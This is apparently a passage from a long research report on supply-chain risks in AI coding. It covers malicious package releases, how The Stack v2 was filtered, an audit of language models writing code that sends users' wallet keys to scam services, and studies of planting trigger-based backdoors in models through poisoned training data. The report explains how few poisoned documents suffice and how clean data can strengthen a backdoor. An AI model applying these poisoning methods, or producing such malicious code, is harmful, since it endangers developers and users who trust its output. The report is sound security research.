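| xz, 2024 | Years of contributions under a false identity | About 5 weeks | Mainly test versions of Linux |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen credentials | Not published | Over 500 packages |
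| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Stolen credentials | Not published | Almost 500 packages |
| litellm, March 2026 | Credentials stolen through a security scanner | 2 h 32 min | Over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions |
| telnyx, March 2026 | Credentials stolen through a security scanner | 3 h 42 min | Not published |
| axios, March 2026 | Maintainer tricked into installing malware | 2 h 54 min | 183 million downloads a week, all versions |
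| TanStack, May 2026 | Abuse of the automated release system | Several hours | 84 versions of 42 packages |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Hijacked GitHub account, then stolen credentials | Not published | Over 400 packages |

### Who is at risk during an exposure window

If a company building a training corpus copied the npm registry once, at a random moment in 2026, the chance that the copy fell within the axios window would be about one in 3,000. For a window as long as event-stream's, it would be about one in seven. A corpus made from repositories would have missed the litellm malware whenever it was copied, because the malware was never in them.

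Installing is different because it happens all the time. A developer who installed axios once, at a random moment in March, had about a 0.4% chance of doing so while the malicious release was available. A company whose coding agents set up a fresh environment for each task might install axios 1,000 times a day. If those installs accept the newest version and are spread evenly over the day, about 120 of them would fetch the malicious release, even though the agents made no mistake in choosing the package. Similarly, a model trained long before the attack could reasonably have recommended `pip install litellm`, and that command would have delivered malware for two and a half hours on 24 March. Waiting a few days before accepting new releases would have outlasted every window in the table that was measured in hours.

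The risk to training data is low, but ChainDrop is a partial exception. The attackers put malicious code into keyv's repository, and the worm added files to other repositories, so copies could remain on GitHub after npm had removed the packages. A later crawl for training data could collect them unless someone had cleaned the repositories first.

Stolen credentials can also remain useful after the window closes. A coding agent often runs on a machine that holds a developer's access keys, and one malicious install can expose all of them. Removing the package from the registry does not cancel those keys, so an attacker can use them to publish another malicious release until their owner cancels them.

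## What open-source material enters training data, and what do filters remove?

Worms such as ChainDrop left malicious files in public repositories, which supply most of the code in open training corpora. How much of that material reaches a model depends on what the corpus builders collect and what they filter out. Few developers explain this in detail, but BigCode, an open research project led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, did so for The Stack v2, a corpus it released in 2024. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each step from the raw archive to the training set of StarCoder2, BigCode's family of code models. Developers still use the corpus. *OctoLong* (2026), for instance, draws some of its training code from it.

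### What The Stack v2 collected

Most of the corpus came from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code. The team took the latest version of the main branch of every GitHub repository archived as of September 2023. It skipped earlier versions, so it left out any malicious change that a project had reversed by then.

Most repositories have a README, which explains what the project does and often how to install it, and many have a manifest. The team discarded most plain text files but kept READMEs and files with "requirement" in their names, such as the requirements.txt in which many Python projects list their dependencies. The training set for the smaller models also included package.json, the manifest of a JavaScript project.

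The team added several other kinds of material:

- GitHub issues, the public threads in which people report bugs and ask for help
- pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, with the reviewers' comments
- notebooks, documents that mix code with text and results
- about 11 million Stack Overflow questions with their answers
- documentation, including pages for the most popular packages on npm, PyPI and eleven other package services

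Repository files made up 85% of the 913 billion unique tokens prepared for the largest model, and documentation made up about 0.2%. The team used the registries to find documentation but did not collect the packages.

The team dropped pull requests that were opened by bots or had words such as "dependency" or "release" in the title. This probably removed a lot of repetitive updates, but it must also have removed many examples of developers replacing a vulnerable or malicious package with a safe one.

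### What the general filters look at

The license filter kept files with no license and files with a permissive license, which lets others reuse the code freely. Malware passes this filter if its author attached no license or copied a permissive one.

The quality filters dropped machine-generated and oddly formatted files, as Codex's had. They also dropped any file with more than 1,024 consecutive characters of encoded data, or consisting mostly of such data. This rule removes some malware, because attackers often hide their code in a long encoded string. But most of the npm malware that Guo and colleagues examined was undisguised, and short, plain code passes these filters.

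The duplicate filter had a much larger effect, cutting the corpus from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, according to Hugging Face. Developers often copy each other's files, and a model learns little from repeated copies. The team broke each file into overlapping runs of five consecutive words and estimated how many runs two files shared. If the shared runs made up at least 70% of all the runs found in either file, the filter treated the files as copies and kept one. It preferred files from repositories with more stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to bookmark, and more forks, which are copies of a project made by other users. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug made the filter discard more files than the team intended.

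Two files can still count as copies after small changes. A file of 1,000 words has 996 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 991 runs out of 1,001, or 99%. Somebody could change about 35 scattered words before the similarity fell below 70%. This offers some protection against tampering. If an attacker hides a few lines in a copy of a popular file, the copy is a near-duplicate, and the filter will usually keep the original because its repository has more stars. The filter offers no such protection if the attacker puts the malicious code in a new file.

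The personal-data filter used a model called StarPII to find and replace names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses. If a malicious script sends stolen data to an IP address, the filter might replace that address and leave the rest of the script unchanged.

Leaked keys in training data are also a supply chain risk. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, most of which are not code corpora, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. Some would let an attacker push code into widely installed software, so published training data could enable a maintainer takeover.

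### What the malware scan found

The team scanned the repository code, pull requests, notebooks and issues for malware, but not the documentation or the Stack Overflow answers. It used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and added signatures from SaneSecurity, which produces them mainly for filtering email. A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware, such as the fingerprint of an exact file or a distinctive sequence of characters inside it. The team left out signatures that SaneSecurity considered likely to cause false alarms.

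The scan removed 59,442 matching files out of 654 million, or 0.009%. Lozhkov and colleagues report no manual check of how many of these were malicious or how much malware remained, so the figure doesn't measure the amount of malware in the corpus.

Most matches were of the kinds that antivirus lists cover best. The most common signature, for malicious Visual Basic scripts, matched 11,876 files, and two of the ten most common signatures were for spam. Plain text files had 13,281 matches, web pages 11,336 and JavaScript files 10,210. Python was not among the ten languages with the most matches, and the tenth had 547, so at most 547 of the more than 50 million Python files in the corpus matched.

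A newer scan suggests that this number is far too low. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector that its developers ran on 120,000 GitHub repositories containing 7.3 million files. Reviewers checked the alerts by hand and confirmed 564 previously unknown malicious repositories, 174 of them in Python. The scan covered about one-ninetieth as many files as The Stack v2's, so at the same density the older corpus would have drawn on about 15,600 malicious Python repositories. The comparison is rough because the collections date from different years, the 120,000 repositories may not be typical of GitHub, and the duplicate filter would have removed some copies. Still, a gap of nearly thirty times suggests that the signatures missed most of the malicious Python code.

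The MalTotal reviewers also set aside 487 repositories whose READMEs described them as security research, penetration testing or malware collections. That was reasonable, since nobody was trying to trick users into running that code. But a corpus builder who crawls GitHub collects these repositories too, and their code may be just as harmful.

Signature scanning works well when someone has already reported the malware and the copy in the corpus has changed little. It cannot determine what a program is for, so it may miss a rewritten password stealer. It may also miss a two-line script that downloads its harmful code from a server, because that code is not in the file. The Stack v2's SaneSecurity signatures dated from November 2023, so they could not include malware identified later.

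### Names that no scanner can flag

Some harmful material contains no malware. For example, a tutorial's README might tell readers to install a typosquatted spreadsheet package using an ordinary install command, and a manifest might list the same package by name, perhaps with a version number. An antivirus program has nothing to detect in either file.

The Stack v2 contains a lot of such text. Its largest training set has more than 81 million files in Markdown, the format of most READMEs. The team kept nearly all the Markdown because they expected it to contain code documentation. The documentation they collected from package services is less of a concern because it covers only the most popular packages, and few malicious packages become popular.

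To catch malicious package names, a filter would have to extract every package name from install commands and manifests and look it up in a list of known malicious packages, such as the public OSV database. BigCode describes no such check, and one would still miss unreported packages.

### Code that exists only in the published package

A developer usually writes code in a repository, builds a package from it and uploads the result to a registry. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) points out that the registry holds its own copy of the code, which may not match the repository. *PyRadar* (2024) notes that a PyPI package may not be traceable to any repository, because PyPI's build tools do not require one.

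Attackers exploit this separation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes two methods. In a build compromise, the attacker tampers with the tools that turn source code into a package. In a publishing compromise, the attacker steals credentials and uploads a malicious package directly. Both have happened recently on npm and PyPI. In each incident the study cites, as in the litellm and xz attacks, the published package differed from the source code that people had reviewed.

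Attackers have a reason to keep malicious code out of the repository. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) notes that people and automated tools can review it more easily there than when it is added during the build or in the registry.

Researchers have used the same separation to find attacks. In *LastPyMile*, Vu, Massacci and colleagues (2021) compared Python packages with their source repositories and showed how the differences could guide malware scanning. They estimated that existing scans for injected malware covered less than 1% of the code in deployed packages. Their method fingerprints the files in the package and the repository, so a reviewer can concentrate on what is only in the package. This should work because attackers usually tamper with only a small part of the code in typosquatted and hijacked packages, according to SFSCON's *LastPyMile*, a conference talk on the method.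 A difference alone proves little, however, because build tools routinely add metadata and compiled files that are not in the repository, as Vu explains in a doctoral thesis.

This gap mostly protects training data by keeping code that exists only in the published version out of a corpus like The Stack v2. Copies can still reach repositories when developers commit a whole folder of installed packages along with their own code, or when researchers publish collections of captured malware. Attackers can also change the repository itself, as they did with keyv.

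The protection does not cover vulnerabilities. Maintainers normally make these mistakes in the repository, so the flawed code appears in both places.

### Old versions with known flaws

None of the filters in The Stack v2 looks for vulnerabilities. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured some of the buggy and vulnerable code left in the dataset by tracing each file's later history in World of Code, a database of more than 26 billion file versions from nearly all public repositories. Every version has a fingerprint calculated from its content, so they could look up a version from The Stack v2 and find any commit (a recorded change) that had replaced it with a newer one. They counted the old version as buggy if the commit message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", and as vulnerable if the message included a CVE number.

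Of the 583 million file versions in the corpus, 17.3% had a newer version somewhere. About 17% of those had a newer version that fixed a bug, so roughly 3% of the corpus, or 17 million files, lacked a known fix.

The study's summary also reports that 2.36% addressed known CVEs. According to its detailed counts, this is a share of the files changed by bug fixes (20,765 of 877,811 in a sample of one commit in 128), not of the corpus or of all outdated files. Multiplying the three shares (17.3%, 17.31% and 2.36%) gives about 0.07% of the corpus, or roughly 400,000 files. This is approximate because the shares come from different samples.

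The researchers checked every file in the smaller, more heavily filtered version of the corpus, which BigCode used for its two smaller models. Of 87.2 million files, 19,944 (0.023%) had a newer version that fixed a known CVE. The commits that changed these files mentioned 6,947 different CVEs. The 0.023% figure is the better supported one, but it has errors in both directions. A commit that fixes a CVE may also change a test or release notes, and the method counts those files as vulnerable. It also misses flaws that developers fix without mentioning a CVE, as many do. In a check of 20 commits from the keyword search for ordinary bug fixes, three were not clearly fixes.

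The method can only find flaws that somebody has fixed. About 58% of the files in the full corpus had no earlier or later version, so their history cannot be used to judge whether they are safe. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that such files have seen little use and may be of low quality, but they did not test this. The true share of vulnerable files is therefore probably well above 0.023%.

The commits that replaced the outdated versions had a median date of June 2020, more than three years before BigCode's snapshot, so recent fixes alone don't explain why the versions were outdated. One likely cause is that developers copy a file into another project and nobody updates the copy when the original project fixes the file.

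The duplicate filter does not solve this problem and can make it worse. A security fix often changes only a few lines, so the filter treats the flawed and repaired versions as duplicates and keeps only one. The Stack v2's filter ranked duplicates by repository popularity first and date second, so it would keep the flawed version if a popular project still had it.

Some newer corpora include earlier versions of each file to teach models how code changes. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) ran BigCode's released duplicate filter over the complete histories of several hundred repositories, supplying the versions in an arbitrary order. Because the filter keeps whichever version it reads first, it kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Supplying the newest versions first raised this to 94% with almost no extra computation. The Stack v2 avoided this problem because it included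 only one version of each repository. A corpus built from histories can also contain malicious changes that the maintainers have since undone.

### Can stars identify good code?

Many corpus builders treat GitHub stars as a sign of quality. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) collected only repositories with at least 10 stars. But people can buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one repository and then became inactive, or that starred the same repositories as many other accounts at about the same time. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and selected 18,617 repositories where fake stars made up a large part of a sudden rise in stars. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of a month's stars, but they were concentrated. In July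 2024, 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had suspected fake-star campaigns.

Most of these campaigns probably promoted malware. By January 2025, 90.42% of the repositories had been deleted, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The names of the deleted repositories usually suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Because their contents were no longer available, He and colleagues inferred the malware from the names and from similar repositories that were still online. One of those posed as a blockchain application but contained code that stole cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes.

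These repositories probably add little to a training corpus, because about 84% were active for less than ten days and a single crawl would miss many of them. Only 229 of the 18,617 were linked to a package in a registry, which suggests that the malware in repositories is largely separate from the malware in registries. But a star threshold offers little protection against a deliberate poisoner, because a single batch of 50 stars is five times daVinci-LLM's minimum. Bought stars could also make the duplicate filter keep a tampered copy over an untampered original with fewer stars.

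Fake stars aside, Jahanshahi and Mockus write that filtering by stars or forks appears ineffective, citing experiments with SantaCoder, an earlier BigCode model.

### What other developers disclose

Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Code Models*, describe a similar process for a family of IBM models. They started with existing public code datasets, including the one used to train the first StarCoder, and added repositories and issues from GitHub. They kept only permissively licensed code, a stricter rule than BigCode's. They also removed files with too many hateful or profane words, a filter that BigCode does not list for The Stack v2. They scanned the source code with ClamAV but did not publish the number of files removed, so readers cannot compare the result with BigCode's.

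Hugging Face released a successor, The Stack v3, in 2026. Its training version has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, collected up to August 2025. The published pipeline covers licenses, duplicates, quality and personal data but does not list a malware scan, though the team may have run one. Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code. Its page for the larger unfiltered version, *The Stack v3*, warns that the files may also contain working credentials.

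| | The Stack v2 (2024) | Granite Code (2024) | The Stack v3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and related material | Repositories, issues, pull requests, notebooks, documentation | Public code datasets, repositories, issues | Repositories, including notebooks |
| Licenses | Permissive or none found | Permissive only | Permissive or none found |
| Which near-duplicate stays | Mainly the one with more stars and forks | Not stated | The one with most stars, then forks |
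| Malware scan | ClamAV and SaneSecurity, 59,442 files removed | ClamAV, no count published | None listed |
| Vulnerability filter | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Other recent projects describe similar filters, none of which is designed to find malware or vulnerable code. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps as language detection, license checks, removal of generated or sensitive content, and removal of near-duplicates. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) relies on code collections from Nvidia and describes them by license, quality, balance between languages and duplication. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which also starts from Nvidia's code, drops whole repositories that contain cloud or server keys, and removes outdated Python 2 code and the answers to well-known tests.

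The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) concludes that no widely adopted security standard exists for code training corpora. Developers who use someone else's corpus have to trust its filtering or filter it themselves.

Less is known about closed models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini, and that Meta and DeepSeek had released the weights of their code models but not the training data. Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that most code models still learn from unreleased data. Outsiders therefore cannot check which sources a closed laboratory used, whether it scanned them for malware, how much it removed, or whether it downloaded packages directly from the registries. If it did download them directly, its corpus would lack the main protection that repository-based corpora have against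 malicious packages.

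## Does malicious training data reappear in the code that models suggest?

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader lost about $2,500 by running a script that ChatGPT had written. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes the conversation, which the trader published. The trader asked for a program to buy tokens on Solana, a blockchain. ChatGPT's first script was for a different blockchain. Its second was harmless and used a legitimate package, but left the trading platform for the user to fill in. The trader then named a popular platform, and the next script sent the order to a fraudulent web service set up to look like a way of trading there. The order included the private key to the trader's wallet, which gives anyone who holds it full control of the money. The trader spent several more rounds with ChatGPT fixing syntax errors in the script, and the wallet was empty within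 30 minutes of a successful run.

The real platform had no official API for placing trades. Legitimate companies offered their own, but these took more work to use because the user's computer signed each transaction and the key never left it. The scammers offered a service that took a single simple request. They had spread its documentation across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, in wording that closely matched what someone with this task would ask for.

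heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the theft, treated it as an example of poisoned training data. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* gives a likelier explanation. The victim's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had found the service by searching the web. The dates point the same way. The founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist said that the scam's domain was only two months old, whereas the training data of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT mainly used at the time, ended in October 2023.

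The theft therefore shows that people will run such code, even after several rounds of debugging in which they could have noticed the problem, but it is poor evidence that harmful training data resurfaces in a model's answers. To test that, researchers must rule out web search, as Chen and colleagues did in the audit that the theft prompted.

### An audit that starts from scam pages

Chen and colleagues began with two public lists of scam websites, with 187,555 and 119,828 entries. Most of the sites had gone offline or could not be read automatically, which left 28,570 pages. Three language models read the visible text of these pages and wrote 265,114 short coding requests of the kind a developer might type. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for each request without searching the web. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and checked it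 with three independent security services, counting it as malicious if at least one flagged it.

The four models wrote 1.06 million programs, and about 44,000 of them contained a malicious address. The rate was 4.24% on average and ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. It stayed between 4.2% and 5.1% when the output of the two GPT models was made more random, so the result does not depend on one particular randomness setting.

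An ordinary developer's risk is probably much lower than 4.24%, because models based every request in the audit on a scam page and were told to write requests "most likely to direct" another model to that page. Someone who wants to total the sales in a spreadsheet is not asking for anything that a scammer has advertised. However, the audit checked only web addresses, so it would have missed a malicious package or a harmful command, and no blocklist includes every scam.

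In 1,991 cases, the request itself contained a known scam address or domain, and all four models wrote malicious code. These cases account for nearly 8,000 of the 44,000 malicious programs, or 18%. The models probably just used the address they were given, so these cases are not evidence about the training data. This behavior is still dangerous, since a user may not know that a site is fraudulent.

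### Why the higher rates are not base rates

To test newer models, the researchers kept only the 3,150 requests, about 1.2% of the total, for which all four earlier models had written malicious code. From these they took all 1,159 that did not name a scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three reviewers then removed 182 that were not really programming tasks, such as requests to summarize a page. The researchers used the remaining 1,377 as a benchmark for seven models from 2025.

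| Model | Malicious code, share of all 1,377 requests | Requests blocked by the model's content filter | Malicious code on the 637 requests that all seven models completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
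| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 49.1% |

The range of 12.9% to 47.3% comes from testing models only on prompts that had led each of four previously tested models to produce malicious code. These rates can be used to rank new models, but they would be much lower on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues call them stress-test rates and warn against treating them as estimates for normal use.

The ranking is more useful, although it partly reflects how often each model refuses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate mainly because its filter blocked two requests in five. On the requests that all seven models completed, the difference between Gemini and GPT-5 was not statistically significant, and both did clearly better than the other five.

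The rates also can't show whether models improved between 2024 and 2025. The benchmark kept only requests on which every model failed the first time, including GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again in November 2025, it failed on only about 50% of them. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Chance may also explain part of the drop, because the output of hosted models can vary between runs and the benchmark selected for first-run failures. Four of the seven newer models had failure rates only slightly below GPT-4o's second result.

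Common safeguards caught few of the malicious programs. A safety filter from Nvidia detected at most 0.7% of any model's malicious code, OpenAI's moderation service detected none, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 8.4%. These tools screen for content such as threats or instructions for crime, but a program that calls a scam service looks like any other program. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its own addresses reduced its rate of malicious code from 50.0% to 29.4%.

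### Did the addresses come from training data?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated training data on a large scale, mainly because models from different companies produced the same malicious domains. All four original models produced the same 2,029 domains, which the researchers attribute to the companies collecting the same public web pages. When given requests that named no scam address, the models also produced 1,105 malicious domains that were missing from the lists the audit started with. The researchers reported the new domains to the maintainers of one list, who have confirmed and added 62 of them.

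But a model can also work out an address from the request. In the study's worked example, the request contains the name of a Bitcoin service, and that name is also a web address. All four models used it, some with a common prefix such as "api", and the security services flagged the result. A model whose training data never mentioned the service could have written the same code, and Grok Code Fast 1 added a comment saying that the address was assumed and that the user should verify it. Chen and colleagues counted the request as one without a scam address because the domain differed from the one on the original list.

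Guessing could also explain why the models agreed. They received identical requests, so a service's name would lead all of them to the same domain even if they had never seen it. The four models shared fewer exact addresses than domains, only 1,119, as we would expect if they got the domain right and made up the rest.

There is some evidence that memorization plays a part. The team ran the benchmark on three sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 models. When the request named a scam address, all three wrote malicious code about 46% of the time. When it did not, the two larger models did so about 40% of the time and the smallest 31%. This fits the contamination explanation, because larger models memorize more of their training data and the gap appears only when the model has to supply the address. However, the smallest model also wrote shorter programs with fewer addresses of any kind, which might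 explain its lower rate, and even 31% is high for a model that can memorize relatively few obscure facts.

Researchers can't check directly whether the malicious addresses came from the training data because the corpora are closed. Of the eleven models in the main tests, Chen and colleagues list a corpus size for only two, and one of those is an unofficial estimate. Researchers could run the same audit on StarCoder2, whose corpus is public, and see whether the malicious addresses it generates appear there. If many did not, guessing would be the better explanation for those.

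Some of the addresses probably come from training data. Models learn the addresses of genuine services from documentation, and would learn a scammer's address the same way if it were on the same sites. The audit does not establish what share of the 4.24% arose this way. The script sends the user's key to the same place either way.

### Do models recognize malware from before their cut-off?

The audit covered web addresses, not packages. A model that learned malicious packages during training might suggest them, and it might also be better at recognizing them. *MalTotal* includes a small test of whether its detector, which asks a language model to judge pieces of code, did well partly because the model had already seen the malware.

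They compared results on packages published before May 2024 with results on 260 malicious packages published after January 2025, when both models they tested were already on sale. With GPT-4o, the F1 score (out of 100) fell from 97.8 to 93.1 for Python and from 93.1 to 89.2 for JavaScript. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 96.3 to 94.1 for Python but hardly changed for JavaScript, where the detector found a larger share of the new malware than of the old.

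The drop may be a weak sign of memorization. The older and newer packages came from different collections, and malware changed between the two periods, which also reduced the accuracy of detectors that use no language model. The older group may even include packages missing from GPT-4o's training data, which ended in October 2023. A model that can identify a malicious package from its code will also not necessarily suggest it to a user, and might avoid it if the training data included a security report about the package. When models invent package names that match those of removed malware, it is similarly unclear whether they memorized the names.

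### Early poisoning experiments

Researchers can study poisoning more directly than contamination because they plant the harmful material themselves and can compare models trained with and without it. Many of these experiments create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a code pattern.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment from 2021 in which Schuster and colleagues made code-completion models suggest vulnerable code in situations the attacker had chosen. The attack could affect all users or only a certain group, such as the developers at one company. When the attackers could only add files to the training data, they succeeded in up to 92.7% of cases with a completion model called Pythia and up to 100% with one that used GPT-2. When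 they controlled the training itself, they reached 100% with both.

This showed that a code model could be poisoned, but the conditions were far from those of a present-day product, and the models were tiny by current standards. The survey treats anything below 5% of the training data as realistic for an attacker to plant, yet even 1% of The Stack v2's largest training set would be about 9 billion tokens. Some later studies poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data, which Yang and colleagues consider impractical. Other work made the planted files harder to detect. According to Chen and colleagues, Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) hid the poison in comments and left out the suspicious parts of the code, so a scanner searching for complete malicious code would find no match.

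### Does an attacker need a share of the corpus or a number of documents?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets safer. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document combined ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random words, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

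The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 malicious documents, but did not work reliably in any with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The number of malicious documents also mattered more than their percentage in other tests. The team further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters (from a newer family also called Pythia) so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained the finished model further on chosen examples) until the trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

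This result may not hold for production code models. The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, while Mellum 2, a mid-sized commercial model, trained on about 10.6 trillion, roughly 40 times as many. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed over a 20-fold increase in data, but it could change over another 40-fold increase. The behavior tested was also simple. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviors such as planting backdoors in code, which earlier work found harder to achieve.

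A backdoor also has to survive the rest of training. In the German experiment, the backdoor's success declined slowly as the model continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They say they did not demonstrate an attack that works from beginning to end.

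According to Anthropic, attackers' main difficulty is getting chosen text into a corpus at all. This may be easier with a code corpus like The Stack v2 than with some others, since anyone can publish a GitHub repository. The Stack v2's duplicate filter would remove most of a batch of near-identical files, but 250 sufficiently different files might pass.

Researchers have since studied agents. For their experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built both the pretraining and later training stages. One attack they considered aims to run an attacker's code remotely. For coding agents, which run commands themselves, this is a more serious threat than an attack that makes a model produce gibberish.

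### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data strengthens the effect of poisoned data, though people often assume it dilutes poison or at least does no harm. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. In the main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael.

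The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the German instruction. The model trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of conversational prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A model trained on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, so extra training time did not explain the result. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

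Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. When every training example has both the trigger and the task, the model cannot tell which of them goes with the new behavior, and attributing it to the task requires a smaller change. Clean examples of the same task without the behavior rule the task out, which leaves the trigger. For P poisoned and C clean examples, the expected strength of the backdoor is

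L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with c much larger than a. With a set to 50 and c to 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match does not confirm the explanation because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

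The formula also helps reconcile this finding with that of Souly and colleagues. When there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term almost vanishes and the backdoor's strength depends only on the number of poisoned examples. A pretraining corpus always contains an enormous amount of clean text, so one would expect the number to matter there rather than the percentage. The connection is rough because the formula describes fine-tuning. The formula also omits an effect that Clarke and colleagues observed, in which adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once poisoned examples became very rare.

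For code models, the finding applies most directly to fine-tuning data. A company might test a purchased dataset by training a model on it, find nothing wrong, and then mix it with its own examples in the same format. Training on the mixture could produce a backdoor that neither part produces alone. Filters that inspect one file at a time would not detect it, just as they would not flag a list of numbers.

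The experiments do not show that this would work in a production code model. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models, and none of their attacks made a model write harmful code. Most experiments trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, the backdoor usually disappeared in later rounds. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the models produced no German. The effect was weaker in a test closer to a safety problem, where models learned to cheat on small tasks under a special instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mixture, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

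### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

None of these studies documents a code model in public use that an attacker has poisoned. The wallet theft comes closest, because the scammers placed their documentation where both people and web crawlers would find it. According to CryptoSlate, the security company Scam Sniffer said that a GitHub user had created several repositories to manipulate AI models. But the same pages would also have deceived developers using a search engine, so they don't prove that models were the target. In the one known theft, ChatGPT probably found the service by searching the web rather than from its training data.

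The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, so ordinary testing could miss it. To trace strange behavior to an attack, someone would have to find the planted material in the training corpus and show that a model trained without it behaved differently. For most commercial models, only the developer has the data to do that.

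## How often is generated code vulnerable?

Models often write vulnerable code even when nobody has poisoned their training data. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic measurement in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, then in preview, that ran on a descendant of Codex. They wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. About 40% of the resulting 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

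The researchers designed each program so that a poor completion could introduce a particular weakness, usually one from an annual list of the 25 most dangerous. They looked for that weakness with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that searches code for known patterns of flaws, and by hand where CodeQL could not check it. They did not test whether the programs worked. The 40% is therefore a failure rate on tasks where a mistake was easy to make, and the rate across everything Copilot wrote in 2021 was probably much lower.

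### A test built from real vulnerabilities

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built a much harder test for coding agents. They collected 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public CVE records and 35 based on flaws that security experts knew from their companies' Java code. For each one, they removed the flawed code from the project and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that said what the code should do but never mentioned security. They did this three times per vulnerability, removing a function, then a whole file, then a large part of the project, which gave 450 tasks in seven languages.

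The agent cannot see the tests used to grade its work. Functional tests check that the program works as intended, and security tests try to exploit the original flaw in the running program. The researchers confirmed that the flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the text of each repair into the flawed code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and rejected any security test that the code then passed.

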